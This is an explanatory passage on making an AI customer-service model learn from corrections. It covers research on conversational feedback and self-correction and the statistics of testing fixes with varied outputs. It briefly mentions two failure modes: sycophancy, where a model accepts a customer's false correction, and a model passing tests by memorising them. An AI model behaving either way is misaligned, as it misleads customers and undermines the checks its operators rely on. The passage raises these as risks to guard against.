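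Customers often reveal the relevant facts one at a time. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) tested the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on mathematics problems presented this way. It solved 92.0% when it received the whole problem at once, but 62.7% when the details arrived over several messages. Training on conversations with a teacher raised the second figure to 69.9%, while training on single answers raised it to 63.7%. When the researchers first trained the model on conversations that contained useful questions, it became more than five times as likely to ask for missing information.

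In both experiments the teacher had access to the right answer or to test results, so following its corrections usually helped. A customer who wrongly insists that the limit is 60 days can sound just like this teacher. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that their training could encourage sycophancy, but they didn't test it. A test would include false corrections, which the model should politely reject.

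### Models that correct themselves

If a model could find its own mistakes, the shop wouldn't have to wait for a complaint. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the planted errors without feedback, which is encouraging. But every answer in that test contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often the model would spoil a good one. Suppose 95% of the shop's drafts are right, and self-review fixes 70% of the wrong ones but spoils 5% of the right ones. Self-review would then raise the share of wrong replies from 5% to 6.25%.

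A model may also fail to recognise a correction that it couldn't have made itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose between Qwen3-8B's fixed and unfixed answers. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the error unaided, compared with 72.2% where it had needed feedback. Asking a model to check its own work therefore helps least with the errors it finds hardest to fix.

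Training can improve self-correction. Klissarov and colleagues trained a model to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution, much as Song and colleagues did with critiques, and then had it comment on its own attempts. It improved over several rounds and did better than when the teacher gave it hints. The researchers suggest that learning from an outside critic keeps the model from repeating itself without making progress. This evidence is early and comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it is still unclear whether a model could find an unkind sentence in its own apology. Self-correction also can't supply a fact the model has no access to, such as last month's change to the returns policy.

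### Testing a fix when outputs vary

Suppose the shop updates the returns page, runs the customer's email again and gets "30 days". One correct reply proves little, because the model samples its replies. If it wrote "60 days" 20% of the time before the update, and the update changed nothing, it would still give ten correct replies in a row 11% of the time and thirty in a row about 0.1% of the time. After 300 correct replies and no wrong ones, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

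That figure applies only to the kind of email tested. Three hundred replies to one email don't show how the model answers customers who phrase the question differently, so it is better to test 300 different emails. Some should be similar cases where the answer must not change, such as questions about faulty kettles, and others should be unrelated to returns. Programmers call this regression testing, or checking that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.

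Chance also affects the comparison between versions. Suppose the old version handles 475 of 500 unrelated emails correctly and the new one 465, a fall from 95% to 93%. If each version had answered a different random set of emails, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.95 × 0.05/500 + 0.93 × 0.07/500)

or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 0.9, so the new version might not be worse at all.

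Giving both versions the same emails makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the new version got 12 emails wrong that the old one got right, and 2 right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, the two kinds of change would be about equally common, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only 1.3% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. A test with too few emails can easily miss a drop in accuracy like this, so the shop should decide in advance how large a drop it would accept and test enough emails to detect it.

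Measuring changes in the frequency of rare events requires far larger tests. Meta's comparison used a million prompts per version, yet the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% rise in Love reactions ran from 0.7% to 18.7%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent and one user can send many prompts.

Running many tests creates false alarms. If the shop runs 40 separate checks, each with a 5% chance of failing by luck, two will fail on average even when nothing is wrong. Repeating the failed checks on new emails shows which problems are real.

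The checks also have to measure the right thing. A program can look for the correct number of days, but an AI judge asked only which reply is better may prefer the uncorrected one, as often happened in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment. The shop should turn each mistake it finds into a permanent test, and keep some test emails out of training so the model can't pass by memorising them.

Even a good set of tests will miss rare mistakes. If an error affects one reply in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that it won't appear in a test of 300 emails. The shop can release the new version to a small share of customers first and keep the old one ready. Among 5,000 replies, the error would almost certainly occur at least once, but employees would still have to find it. They should read a random sample of replies as well as the complaints, because customers rarely complain about a mistake that pleases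 them.
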